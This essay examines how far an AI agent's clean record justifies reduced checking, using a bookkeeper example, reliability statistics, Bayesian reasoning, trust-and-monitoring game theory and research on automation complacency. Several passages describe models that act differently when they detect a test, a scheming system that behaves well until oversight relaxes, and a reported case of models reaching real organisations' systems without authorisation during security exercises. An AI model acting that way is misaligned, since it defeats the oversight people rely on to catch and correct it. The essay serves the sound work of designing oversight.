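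Only batches that she checked count in full. If she had released 100 but matched only 20, her limit would be about 14%. The other 80 count partly if errors tend to bring complaints. If suppliers reported half of all errors, 80 batches without a complaint would count as much as roughly 40 checked ones. For errors that suppliers have little reason to report, such as double payments, a lack of complaints is much weaker evidence.

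Counting invoices instead of batches would give her a lower limit on the error rate, but that limit is valid only if errors occur independently from one invoice to the next. At 50 invoices to a batch, she has seen 5,000 correct ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of 0.06%. If the agent misreads one supplier's layout, however, it will probably misread every invoice from that supplier, and 50 invoices in a layout it can read may teach her little more than one would.

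When she stops checking also matters. Suppose she restarts her count after every error and stops when she reaches 29 correct batches in a row. An agent that gets one batch in ten wrong will eventually pass this test, on average after about 200 batches. She would then report that its failure rate was below 10%, because she had waited for a lucky run.

### Failures too rare to count

An error in one batch out of a hundred may be tolerable when the usual error costs a few euros. Some errors have to be far rarer, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing alone can't show that they are that rare. It discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is more reasonable than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure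 rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Suppose a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and an observer has no prior knowledge of its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the probability of its running for a further *t* hours without failure is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). The odds are therefore even that it will run for as long again, just as they were for the bookkeeper's next hundred batches. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, testers would need to have already watched it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They could run many copies at once, but the copies would add much less evidence if they all met the same conditions.

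An observer who starts with a stronger belief can reach a stronger conclusion. But if testers have only 1,000 hours for the test and want even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure, they must more or less believe it will run that long before they begin, so the test adds almost nothing.

Finding and repairing faults improves a program less and less, because testers find and repair the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can become confident that it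 hasn't only by running the program for a long time again.

Another remedy is to add a second checker, but how much this helps depends on whether the two checkers' failures are independent. If the agent and a second agent each miss one forged invoice in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same invoice only once in 10,000. In experiments with programs written by separate teams, reliability improved much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If nobody knows how the two agents' failures are related, *R-BED* recommends assuming only that the joint failure rate is no higher than the lower of the two individual rates, which in this example is still one in a hundred.

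Some software is very reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for this came from operating very many switches, not from testing beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini thought better statistical methods would not solve the problem, which is a shortage of evidence. They cited British guidance for nuclear power, which did not allow anyone to assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower failure rate must get it from other protections.

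### The same limits for AI agents

Developers of AI agents face an extra complication because their agents do fail in tests. They can repair or plan for each failure they see, but they also want to know how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that statisticians developed to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. It gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit holds however often the developer checks it, so stopping the tests at a lucky moment doesn't invalidate it.

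One test used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. At first, the chance that a session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15%. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify, at 95% confidence, that this chance had fallen below 10%. When nothing goes wrong, 29 trials are enough to certify a 10% limit at the same confidence. The test needed many more because new kinds of failure kept appearing and the chance of another fell slowly.

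Li and colleagues cut the number of trusted labels they needed from 3,045 to 896 by also checking with a cheaper, less accurate judge, but they then needed 8,943 sessions. They also acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. If an event is too rare to show up in any feasible sample and could do unlimited harm, sampling can't limit the expected damage.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad response, even if it usually produces a good one. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This is real progress over counting failures, because near misses also count as evidence. But the forecast extends a trend, and a failure that only a very different kind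 of query would cause may not show up in that trend.

### Two agents with the same record

The calculations about the bookkeeper's batches assume that errors fall at random, with the same chance every time, but she worries that this isn't true for suppliers who change banks. She can compare these two possibilities using Bayes' rule. She updates the odds between them by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of her evidence if one possibility is true, divided by its probability if the other is.

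An agent that gets 5% of batches wrong at random would produce 100 correct batches with probability 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006. An agent that is always correct would certainly produce them, so the likelihood ratio is also about 0.006. If she began by thinking the two agents equally likely, the odds in favour of the unreliable one are now about 1 to 169.

An agent with conditional misbehaviour might handle every kind of invoice in her record perfectly but approve forged requests to pay into a new bank account. It too would certainly have produced the 100 correct batches, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between this agent and the sound one do not change. A million more batches of the same kinds would not change them either.

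Suppose she began with all three possibilities in mind:

| What the agent is like | Her probability before | Probability of 100 correct batches | Her probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 49% | 1 | 97.4% |
| Wrong in 5% of batches, at random | 50% | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Wrong only in cases unlike those seen | 1% | 1 | 2.0% |

She is right to be much more confident than before. Yet her probability of conditional misbehaviour has doubled, because the record has nearly ruled out an unreliable agent and that probability has moved to the other two possibilities. More than three quarters of her remaining doubt is now about conditional misbehaviour, which more batches of the same kinds can't settle. However many she adds, her probability that the agent is always correct will never pass 98%.

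The ratio is exactly 1 only if the dangerous case never appears among the batches she checks. If it appears in one batch in 1,000 and the agent always mishandles it, 100 correct batches give a ratio of about 0.9, hardly better than 1. She would have to check about 3,000 batches to bring the ratio down to 0.05.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a test can't distinguish between two hypotheses about a language model if each possible result has the same probability under both. He is especially concerned with models that react to signs of being tested. To show that such a model is possible, he trained a small one to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. The experiment doesn't show how common such models are. Santos-Grueiro still thinks tests are useful for finding faults and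 measuring how a model behaves in the conditions they cover.

### Russell's chicken

The best-known illustration of this problem is in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), where a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

The chicken was right to expect breakfast every morning but the last. But the breakfasts didn't show the man's purpose, because he would have fed the chicken daily whether he wanted to keep it or eat it. Each breakfast therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two purposes. Similarly, the bookkeeper may be right to expect that tomorrow's ordinary batch will be correct, but wrong to conclude that she knows what the agent would do with every possible invoice.

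Russell accepted learning from experience, despite his example of the chicken. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, he endorses a principle that enough cases without an exception bring a general law as close to certainty as we like. The table shows that this is too strong when a rival explanation predicts the same cases, because the law's probability then levels off below certainty. But Russell adds that probabilities are relative to the evidence, and that other evidence may change them greatly. For example, someone who has seen only white swans may be slower to conclude that all swans are white if they know that colour varies a great deal within many species.

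### Evidence that would tell the agents apart

The chicken needed to see what had happened to other chickens. The bookkeeper needs evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and the most direct way to get it is to test the system on the kind of case she is worried about.

Suppose a faulty agent would mishandle half of all forged requests to change a supplier's bank details. If the vendor tries ten such requests on a copy of her agent and it handles all of them correctly, the likelihood ratio is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001, so the odds of this fault fall from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 50,000. These ten well-chosen cases lower the odds more than a million ordinary batches could. The calculation fails if the agent can tell that the requests are staged.

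She can apply the same idea to her own files without staging anything, by checking unusual invoices more often than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues' method corrects for this deliberate selection if the tester knows how often each kind of task comes up in the test and in real use, and if no kind that matters in real use is missing or extremely rare in the test.

Other customers' experience could help too. If a dangerous kind of invoice reaches her once in 1,000 batches, then 1,000 offices that each handle one batch a day will together receive one a day on average. But this helps only if the offices check what the agent does with those invoices and report what they find. If a vendor cites 1,000 satisfied offices, they may be satisfied only because they have stopped checking.

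Evidence can also come from sources other than the agent's behaviour. Santos-Grueiro argues that when behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, an examiner needs information about the model's structure or internal workings. Facts about the vendor are also evidence. If she learned that the vendor's engineers had never tried the agent on a change of bank details, she should think the fault more likely, even though her record of 100 batches would be unchanged.

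All of these methods test for a fault that somebody has thought of. Ten correct responses to forged bank details barely change the odds that the system mishandles credit notes.

### The same doubt about people

A defender of habit may reply that this reasoning would also rule out trusting people. A clerk who has handled small sums honestly for ten years might be waiting for a large one. His record is just as likely if he is waiting as if he is honest, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. Russell points out that without induction, we would have no reason to think that a friend walking towards us did not have an enemy's mind.

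The same arithmetic applies to people, and employers act on it. Many firms require two signatures for a large payment, and some banks make employees take two consecutive weeks of leave so that a colleague sees their work. These rules would make little sense if an honest record with small sums proved how someone would treat large ones.

But the bookkeeper knew a lot about clerks before she met this one. She is a person herself, has met hundreds of others, and knows roughly what tempts them. She can be nearly certain that a clerk who matches invoices well won't start approving forgeries because somebody has changed a sentence at the top of the page. She has no comparable experience with language models, and a small change in wording can greatly change what they do, as peralice's informal experiment suggested. So even before she looks at any record, she has reason to give more weight to odd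 conditions for the agent than for the clerk.

Some imaginable conditions are too improbable to take seriously. Nobody's record up to today can count against the hypothesis that they will turn dishonest next Tuesday. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the hypothesis keeps its prior probability, which was close to zero. But fraudsters do send forged changes of bank details, and the bookkeeper can see that few or none of her 100 batches contained one.

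She could know the agent better than the clerk in one respect. Someone with access to the agent can test it on fifty versions of the same invoice, using copies that have no memory of one another, whereas nobody can copy a clerk fifty times and offer each copy a different bribe. The doubt is stronger about the agent only until someone runs such tests.

### When a record carries over

Even a good record may have come from conditions that no longer hold. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software has a reliability only in a particular environment. The same operating system fails much more often at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to turn a failure rate from one environment into a prediction for another, and no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

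Laplace's rule of succession assumes a constant chance of success, but that chance may change whenever the vendor updates the agent. The vendor's earlier successes are only weak evidence that a new version will be good. If the last five versions were all good and the bookkeeper knows nothing else, the rule gives a probability of 6/7 that the next will be good too, and even this treats the versions as similar trials.

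Researchers on self-driving cars have a more careful way to reuse an old record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car with a record from autumn and winter that will now drive the same roads in spring and summer. The assessor must state how confident she is that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Suppose the bookkeeper is 95% sure that the old agent fails in fewer than 3% of batches, and 90% sure that the update is no worse. Her two doubts add up to at most 15%, so she can be at least 85% sure that the new agent also fails in fewer than 3%. If she is 90% sure about each of ten updates in a row, her possible doubts add up to more than 100%, and the old record no longer guarantees any level of confidence in the latest agent.

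She can rebuild her confidence in the new version while little is at risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy self-driving cars in stages, so that early risks stay small while the record of safe driving grows. An office could let an updated agent handle only small domestic bills at first.

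A record with those bills would still not carry over automatically to large foreign ones, because the task and the stakes are different. Large payments also attract more determined fraudsters, so the agent may face harder cases.

Suppliers' incentives can change even if the software and the invoices look the same. While the bookkeeper matched every batch, a supplier who padded a bill could expect her to catch it. Once suppliers learn that nobody opens the files, padding becomes more attractive. Her record of 100 correct batches comes from the period when she was checking. If she stops checking because of that record, she changes one of the conditions that produced it.

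Sometimes nobody knows that a condition has changed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the models connected. The models also ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. These are the company's own findings, which Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

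Anthropic found the incidents in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how a model acts when it reaches a real system by mistake, because most of the other runs may never have put a model in that position. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One carried on, one concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

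## How much checking is worth its cost once trust is established

The bookkeeper can't conclude from a clean record that she may stop checking for good, and checking every batch takes up much of the time the agent saves. She needs to check some batches but not all. Game theorists have studied how closely to watch a partner who may take advantage when unobserved, and engineers have studied how often to inspect a machine that may fail unnoticed. The bookkeeper has both problems, because her agent might go wrong by accident and a vendor or supplier might exploit her inattention.

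### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring. On this definition, people trust a partner when they have seen enough good conduct to stop checking every action. The idea draws heavily on Luhmann's view that trust saves attention. The definition also makes trust easy to measure, because an observer can count checks without knowing what the truster feels or, if the truster is an AI system, how it works inside.

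Economists have often measured trust with the Trust Game. One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent is the measure of trust, but sending money is also the cooperative move, so the game can't show whether trust leads to cooperation. Counting how often a player checks on the partner separates trust from cooperation, because a player can cooperate in every round while still watching the partner closely.

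Baltes and colleagues warned that people who skip checks may just be short of time. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, partly avoids this problem by comparing each AI agent with a version of itself that has no memory of its partner. Four agents had to find a four-part password, and each could pay a coin to work out a teammate's part for itself. An agent that offered a wrong password died in the game, and if no agent offered a password, the game eliminated one at random.

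When the teammate was always reliable, four of the six models checked about 60% to 85% less than their memoryless versions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 to 5.7. Checking had the same cost in both conditions, so the cost alone can't explain the drop. The agent that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario where the teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. The game was designed with that penalty, so the result shows only that constant checking can hurt performance, not that it usually does.

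### A game in which checking costs something

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, model this kind of trust as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 2, so each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, cooperating can be the better choice, because players can respond to what their partner did before.

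In most versions of the game, players see their partner's moves for free. Han and colleagues add a monitoring cost, ε, for finding out whether a move was cooperative. Their example is a shop's chatbot, which cooperates by recommending what suits the customer and defects by pushing something more expensive. The customer has to compare products herself to tell which it did. The bookkeeper's vendor might similarly defect by moving her agent to a cheaper, less accurate model without telling her.

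Some players always cooperate or always defect, and never pay to check. The others follow one of three strategies:

- A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. This requires knowing that move, so the player pays ε in every round.
- A truster starts with tit-for-tat and keeps a score of the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections. When the score reaches a threshold, θ, the truster begins cooperating without looking, and checks each round only with probability *p*. If a check reveals a defection, the truster returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.
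- An exploiter also starts with tit-for-tat, cooperates until the score reaches θ, and defects in every round after that.

By default, the game lasts 50 rounds, θ is 3, and both *p* and ε are 0.25. With a partner who keeps cooperating, a truster pays for three checks at the start and then, on average, for checks in a quarter of the remaining 47 rounds. The cost per round is

(3 × 0.25 + 47 × 0.25 × 0.25) / 50 ≈ 0.074.

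A tit-for-tat player pays 0.25. Two trusters therefore earn about 0.93 a round each when they meet, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75.

An exploiter can take advantage of this saving. In each round from the fourth on, the truster has a one in four chance of discovering the defection, so the exploiter gets about 1/0.25 = 4 free rounds on average, compared with only one against a tit-for-tat player. If the truster checked with probability 0.05, the exploiter would get (1 − 0.95<sup>47</sup>)/0.05, or about 18.

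Four free rounds are not enough to make betrayal profitable. An exploiter earns 2 in each free round, instead of 1 from continued cooperation, but earns nothing after the truster finds out. Betrayal is therefore profitable only if the free rounds make up at least about half of the 47 that remain. With these payoffs, betraying a truster earns more than being one only when trusters check in fewer than about 3.5% of rounds.

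In the default case, the truster loses 1 in each of the four free rounds. She then loses 0.25 a round watching a partner who will never cooperate again, which adds up to nearly 11 over the rest of the game. A real customer would cancel her subscription, so the model overstates how much a betrayed truster loses.

### When trusters prevail and when exploiters do

To find out which strategies would last, Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who imitate one another. Players are more likely to copy someone who earns more than they do, but copying is still largely down to chance. If the other player earns 0.5 more a round, the probability of copying rises only from 50% to about 51%. Occasionally, a player tries a strategy that nobody else is using. Han and colleagues then calculate the share of time the whole population spends on each strategy.

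Trusters are the most common type when the monitoring cost is between 0 and about 0.3. Tit-for-tat does about as well when checking is free but quickly becomes rarer as the cost rises. When the cost is very high, most of the time everyone defects. Even then, there is more cooperation than there would be if trusters and exploiters were not possible types.

Trust also depends on how much is at stake and how long the relationship lasts. In games of about 20 rounds, Han and colleagues varied the payoffs while keeping the cost of checking the same. At a tenth of the normal stakes, the gains from cooperation were too small to justify any checking, and defectors prevailed. Trusters did best across a wide middle range of stakes. At a thousand times the normal stakes, they almost disappeared and exploiters took over, because a betrayal gained more than cooperation could in the few rounds left. In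 longer games, trusters remained the most common type even at high stakes. An office that expects to use the same vendor for years is in a better position to trust than one whose vendor is about to close down.

Trusters also had to keep checking. If they checked too rarely, tit-for-tat players replaced them when the cost of checking was low, exploiters when it was moderate, and defectors when it was high. At low cost, trusters who checked too rarely helped exploiters spread, which left less cooperation than there would have been without any trust-based strategies.

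Trusters do well with a threshold of only three good rounds, even though three clean trials would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 63%. Raising the threshold to 5 or 10 rounds hardly changed the results. A longer trial doesn't expose an exploiter who cooperates until it is over, so the truster's main protection is the checking she does afterwards.

Han and colleagues give the exploiter the same threshold as the truster, so he knows exactly when she will start checking less. They call this the worst case and suggest that users avoid revealing how they decide whom to trust. The bookkeeper may find this hard, because if she opens the invoice files through the vendor's software, the vendor can see when she stops checking them.

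Han and colleagues use the model to explain how a habit of checking less could spread among people who copy what works. But the bookkeeper can't tell from a strategy's success in a population which kind of partner she has, and each result depends on the strategies they included. They left out, for example, an exploiter who defects once and then behaves well for a long time.

### Milder conflicts and honest mistakes

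A vendor's interests may conflict with the bookkeeper's less sharply than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Perret and colleagues therefore vary the payoffs to cover two milder games. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but one who tries it alone goes hungry, so each needs to know that the other will join in.

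Trusters are common in all three games, but they increase cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect is high. In a Stag Hunt, players who check help cooperation get started. Once cooperation is established, players who always cooperate can take over, because checking lowers a player's payoff. If the vendor profits from accurate invoices as much as the bookkeeper does, their relationship is closer to a Stag Hunt, and her checks do less to keep the vendor honest.

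Perret and colleagues also let players make mistakes, such as defecting when they meant to cooperate. Tit-for-tat players answer each defection with another, so a single mistake can set off repeated retaliation. If two of them each err in 2% of rounds, they have about a 13% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a mistake. A truster doesn't notice a mistake in a round she doesn't check, so cooperation continues. Trusters were still fairly common when players erred in 5% of rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they increased cooperation most when the error rate was about 2% to 3%, and in the Stag Hunt, they helped only if errors were possible.

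The bookkeeper benefits less from overlooking mistakes. She can correct a duplicate payment she finds and keep using the agent without risking a feud, but if she misses it, the firm has paid twice.

How much monitoring is best also depends on the game. When trusters checked with probability 0.04 instead of 0.25, cooperation increased in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but decreased in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Perret and colleagues did not let the threshold or the checking probability evolve, and they assumed that lost trust never returns. Chen's AI agents, by contrast, gradually checked less again after a teammate's failure, though this took longer than with a teammate who had been reliable from the start.

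There is some evidence that people reduce their checking the way trusters do. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment by Goeschl and Jarke in which players of a repeated Trust Game could check what their partner had done. They checked less when checking cost money, and less in later rounds.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to a scheming AI system, which behaves well until its developers relax their oversight and then pursues other aims. The comparison is useful but may overstate how well spot checks would work on such a system. The exploiter in the model can't tell which rounds the truster will check, but an AI system that recognised every check in advance could behave well in only those rounds. The bookkeeper avoids this problem if she checks only finished batches.

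### Users, developers and penalties

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same choices, which fits a customer and a software company poorly. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, give them different ones. A developer makes either safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI, for which it may have to pay a penalty. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. The others respond to what they find:

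- Tit-for-tat users check in every round and stop using a product that they find to be unsafe.
- Trusters check until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then only occasionally.
- Distrusters stay away after several unsafe rounds, but look occasionally to see whether the product has improved.

In one worked case, a developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its product. Safety costs it 0.5 a round, and the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1. If users never check, unsafe AI earns 3.9 a round and safe AI 3.5, so the developer has no financial reason to make its AI safe. If users check and leave after the first unsafe round of ten, unsafe AI earns 3.9 once, an average of 0.39 a round. Safe AI then earns the developer far more, even though the penalty is much smaller than the cost of safety.

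Bashir and colleagues find three simple situations that can last in the long run:

- Users refuse the technology and developers make it unsafe. This can last if unsafe AI does users more harm than good.
- Users adopt unsafe AI without checking it. This can last if unsafe AI is still of some use to them and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Users adopt safe AI without checking it. This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

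They conclude that the safe outcome requires penalties that exceed the cost of safety and checks inexpensive enough for users to make occasionally. Once everyone has adopted safe AI, the penalty alone keeps developers from switching to unsafe AI, but checking affects whether users and developers reach that situation. If unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty is large enough, they could instead end up with unsafe products that nobody uses.

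Bashir and colleagues also simulated what happens when the penalty is only a fifth of the cost of safety. When the cost of checking was very low, developers soon made safe products. When a check cost 0.5, users stopped checking, developers turned to unsafe AI, and users started checking again, in a repeating cycle. When a check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then abandoned the technology.

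In another set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of imitation. A minority of trusters survived at moderate monitoring costs, and their occasional checks were enough to discourage unsafe development. When the learners experimented more, 56% of developers stayed safe even at a monitoring cost of 2. Other customers' checks might therefore protect a bookkeeper who never checks. But developers in the model treat all their users alike, while a real vendor might learn which offices check and serve the others less carefully.

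The model also leaves out developers that behave well until users trust them and then defect. Its developers are always safe or always unsafe, so users who check discover an unsafe one at once, and trusters never start checking it less often. The model therefore can't show how often trusters would need to check to deter a developer that waited. The penalty applies even when no user is checking, which assumes that someone else, such as a regulator or a journalist, finds out.

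### A rate for spot checks

None of the three game-theoretic papers derives a checking rate that the bookkeeper could use. She can estimate one roughly with a simple calculation if the danger is an accidental fault that persists until someone finds it. Maintenance engineers have long reasoned in a similar way. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, for instance, minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from an undetected failure.

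The bookkeeper has to choose *p*, the share of batches to check at random. This requires four estimates: the cost *c* of checking a batch, the chance *h* that the agent turns bad at any given batch, the loss *L* from each bad batch, and the chance *d* that checking a bad batch reveals the fault.

Checking costs her *cp* per batch on average. Once the agent has turned bad, she discovers the fault in each batch with probability *pd*, so it lasts for about 1/(*pd*) batches and costs *L*/(*pd*). Since a fault begins with probability *h*, and faults are rare, her total expected cost per batch is about

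*cp* + *hL*/(*pd*).

More checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*p*\* = √(*hL*/(*cd*)).

Suppose a check takes 10 euros' worth of her time, the agent turns bad once in 1,000 batches, each bad batch costs 200 euros, and a check always reveals the fault. Then *p*\* is √(0.001 × 200/10), or about 0.14, so she should check about one batch in seven. Her total cost is about 2.83 euros a batch, half for checks and half for errors. Checking every batch would cost her about 10 euros a batch. Checking only one in fifty would cost about the same, because a fault would go unnoticed for much longer.

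Her estimates needn't be exact. If the agent turned bad four times as often as she thought, the best checking rate would only double. Checking either 10% or 20% of batches instead of 14% would raise her cost from 2.83 to 3 euros.

She could also check at regular intervals. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a failure then goes undetected for half the interval on average. With the same figures, she would do best to check every tenth batch, at a total cost of about 2 euros a batch. A regular schedule is therefore cheaper for catching accidental failures. But someone who knew the schedule could cheat on the nine batches in between, so random checks may be worth the extra 83 cents a batch.

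The calculation treats every check as equally thorough. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) instead models how long someone should spend checking each draft that an AI system produces. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*<sup>−*V*/κ</sup>, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In the main example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed error causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

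Above that rate, an ideal checker spends more time on drafts from a less reliable system, and lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts however reliable the system is. A better system saves her time but doesn't make her finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%. She would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below that level.

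In this model, trusting too much wastes more time than trusting too little. Suppose a system's error rate is well above 8.5% and ten times what the checker believes. She spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but counting the time lost to errors she misses, she is 33.5 minutes worse off. If she overestimated the error rate tenfold instead, she would lose only about 7 minutes.

Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer had explicit instructions about costs, so the experiment is weak evidence about people, who may not know how much an error will cost.

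### When a check can miss the fault

Someone who opens a file can still overlook the mistake in it. Han and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that a check always reveals what the partner did. If checks detected only half of the defections they covered, the exploiter would get about 8 free rounds instead of 4, and if they detected only one in ten, he would get about 28. In that last case, betrayal would leave him better off even though the truster was checking a quarter of the rounds.

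Less reliable checks also make the bookkeeper's spot checks more expensive, as *d* falls and the other figures stay the same:

| Chance that a check reveals the fault (*d*) | Best share of batches to check | Total cost per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | about €2.80 |
| 0.5 | 20% | €4 |
| 0.1 | 45% | about €9 |
| 0.02 | 100% | about €20 |

At first, she should make up for weaker checks by doing more of them. But if she could match a batch reliably by hand for 10 euros, the agent would stop saving her money once *d* fell below about 0.08. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes the related point that a tool can pay for itself even when someone reviews everything, but only if checking an output costs much less than producing it.

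When *d* is below 0.02, the formula gives an impossible checking rate of more than 100% of batches. It stops being useful as *d* approaches zero, because it assumes that she will find the fault reasonably soon. A check that can't reveal a fault still costs 10 euros and prevents no loss, so at *d* = 0 she should do no checks of that kind, however serious the fault. Maintenance researchers have more exact methods for imperfect checks. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, for example, calculates the best schedule when tests take time and can miss a failure.

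The formula also treats the chance of trouble as unaffected by how often she checks. That may be true of an accidental fault but not of a supplier who pads bills. Suppose he gains 100 euros from a padded bill that goes unnoticed and loses 900 if the office catches him. Padding pays if his risk of detection is below 10%. Checking 14% of batches would deter him if every check revealed the padding. If half the checks missed it, his risk would be only 7%, and padding would still pay.

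She could get more from the same number of checks by choosing which batches to open. Gibbs (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, develops methods for choosing which AI decisions an expert should review, based on a confidence score for each. They keep the fraction of errors that go unaudited below a limit the user sets, without relying on assumptions about how the cases arise. But the limit doesn't account for the size of the errors, and a single forged payment could cost more than hundreds of duplicates.

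Random spot checks work well for faults that recur and cause moderate losses each time. They are a poor defence against misbehaviour that occurs only in certain situations, such as approving forged changes of bank details. A bookkeeper who checks a random 14% of batches has an 86% chance of not checking the one that contains a given forged request, so she would do better to check every change of bank details and fewer ordinary invoices.

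## How people's checking changes as they get used to an AI system

The bookkeeper who opens the file on every change of bank details is protected only if she notices a forged request. After a hundred genuine requests, she may read the next one less closely than she read the early ones and be more likely to miss a forgery, even though she still opens every file. Psychologists began measuring this kind of change decades ago, in people whose job was to watch machines that nearly always worked.

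### Complacency in the cockpit

Pilots and plant operators often hand a task to an automated system but remain responsible for catching its failures. Automation complacency is a decline in their attention to those failures, typically after the system has worked well for a while.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment in 1993. Volunteers ran a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for engine malfunctions, and they had to spot the malfunctions it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some volunteers, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

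After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the steady routine were catching about a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, while those with the changeable routine were catching about four fifths. When people had only the engine to watch, they caught nearly all of the missed malfunctions, whether or not the routine was steady. The volunteers with the steady routine could therefore read the gauges well enough, but they probably didn't look at them often, because the steering and the fuel needed constant attention and the gauges didn't seem to.

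The bookkeeper works in similar conditions. She checks invoices in between answering phone calls and doing the payroll, and her agent never has a period of poor performance that would remind her it can fail.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. More reliable systems also seem to encourage it. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when their automated aid was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

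A more accurate agent can still be safer overall, even if its user catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one agent gets one batch in 100 wrong and its user catches half of the errors, while another gets one in 1,000 wrong and its user catches only 5%. The first firm lets through one bad batch in every 200, and the second about one in every 1,050, so the second loses less if each error costs the same.

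People can also miss failures for reasons other than complacency. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* points out that anyone who watches for rare signals gets worse at it as the hours pass. This decline comes from the length of the watch and would occur even if the watcher thought the machine was unreliable. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, suggested that an operator who looks at a gauge exactly as often as its record warrants will still miss some failures between looks. Calling her complacent requires some standard for how often she should have looked. For example, a bookkeeper who decides to open one batch in seven after a sensible estimate of the costs isn't complacent for leaving the other six unopened.

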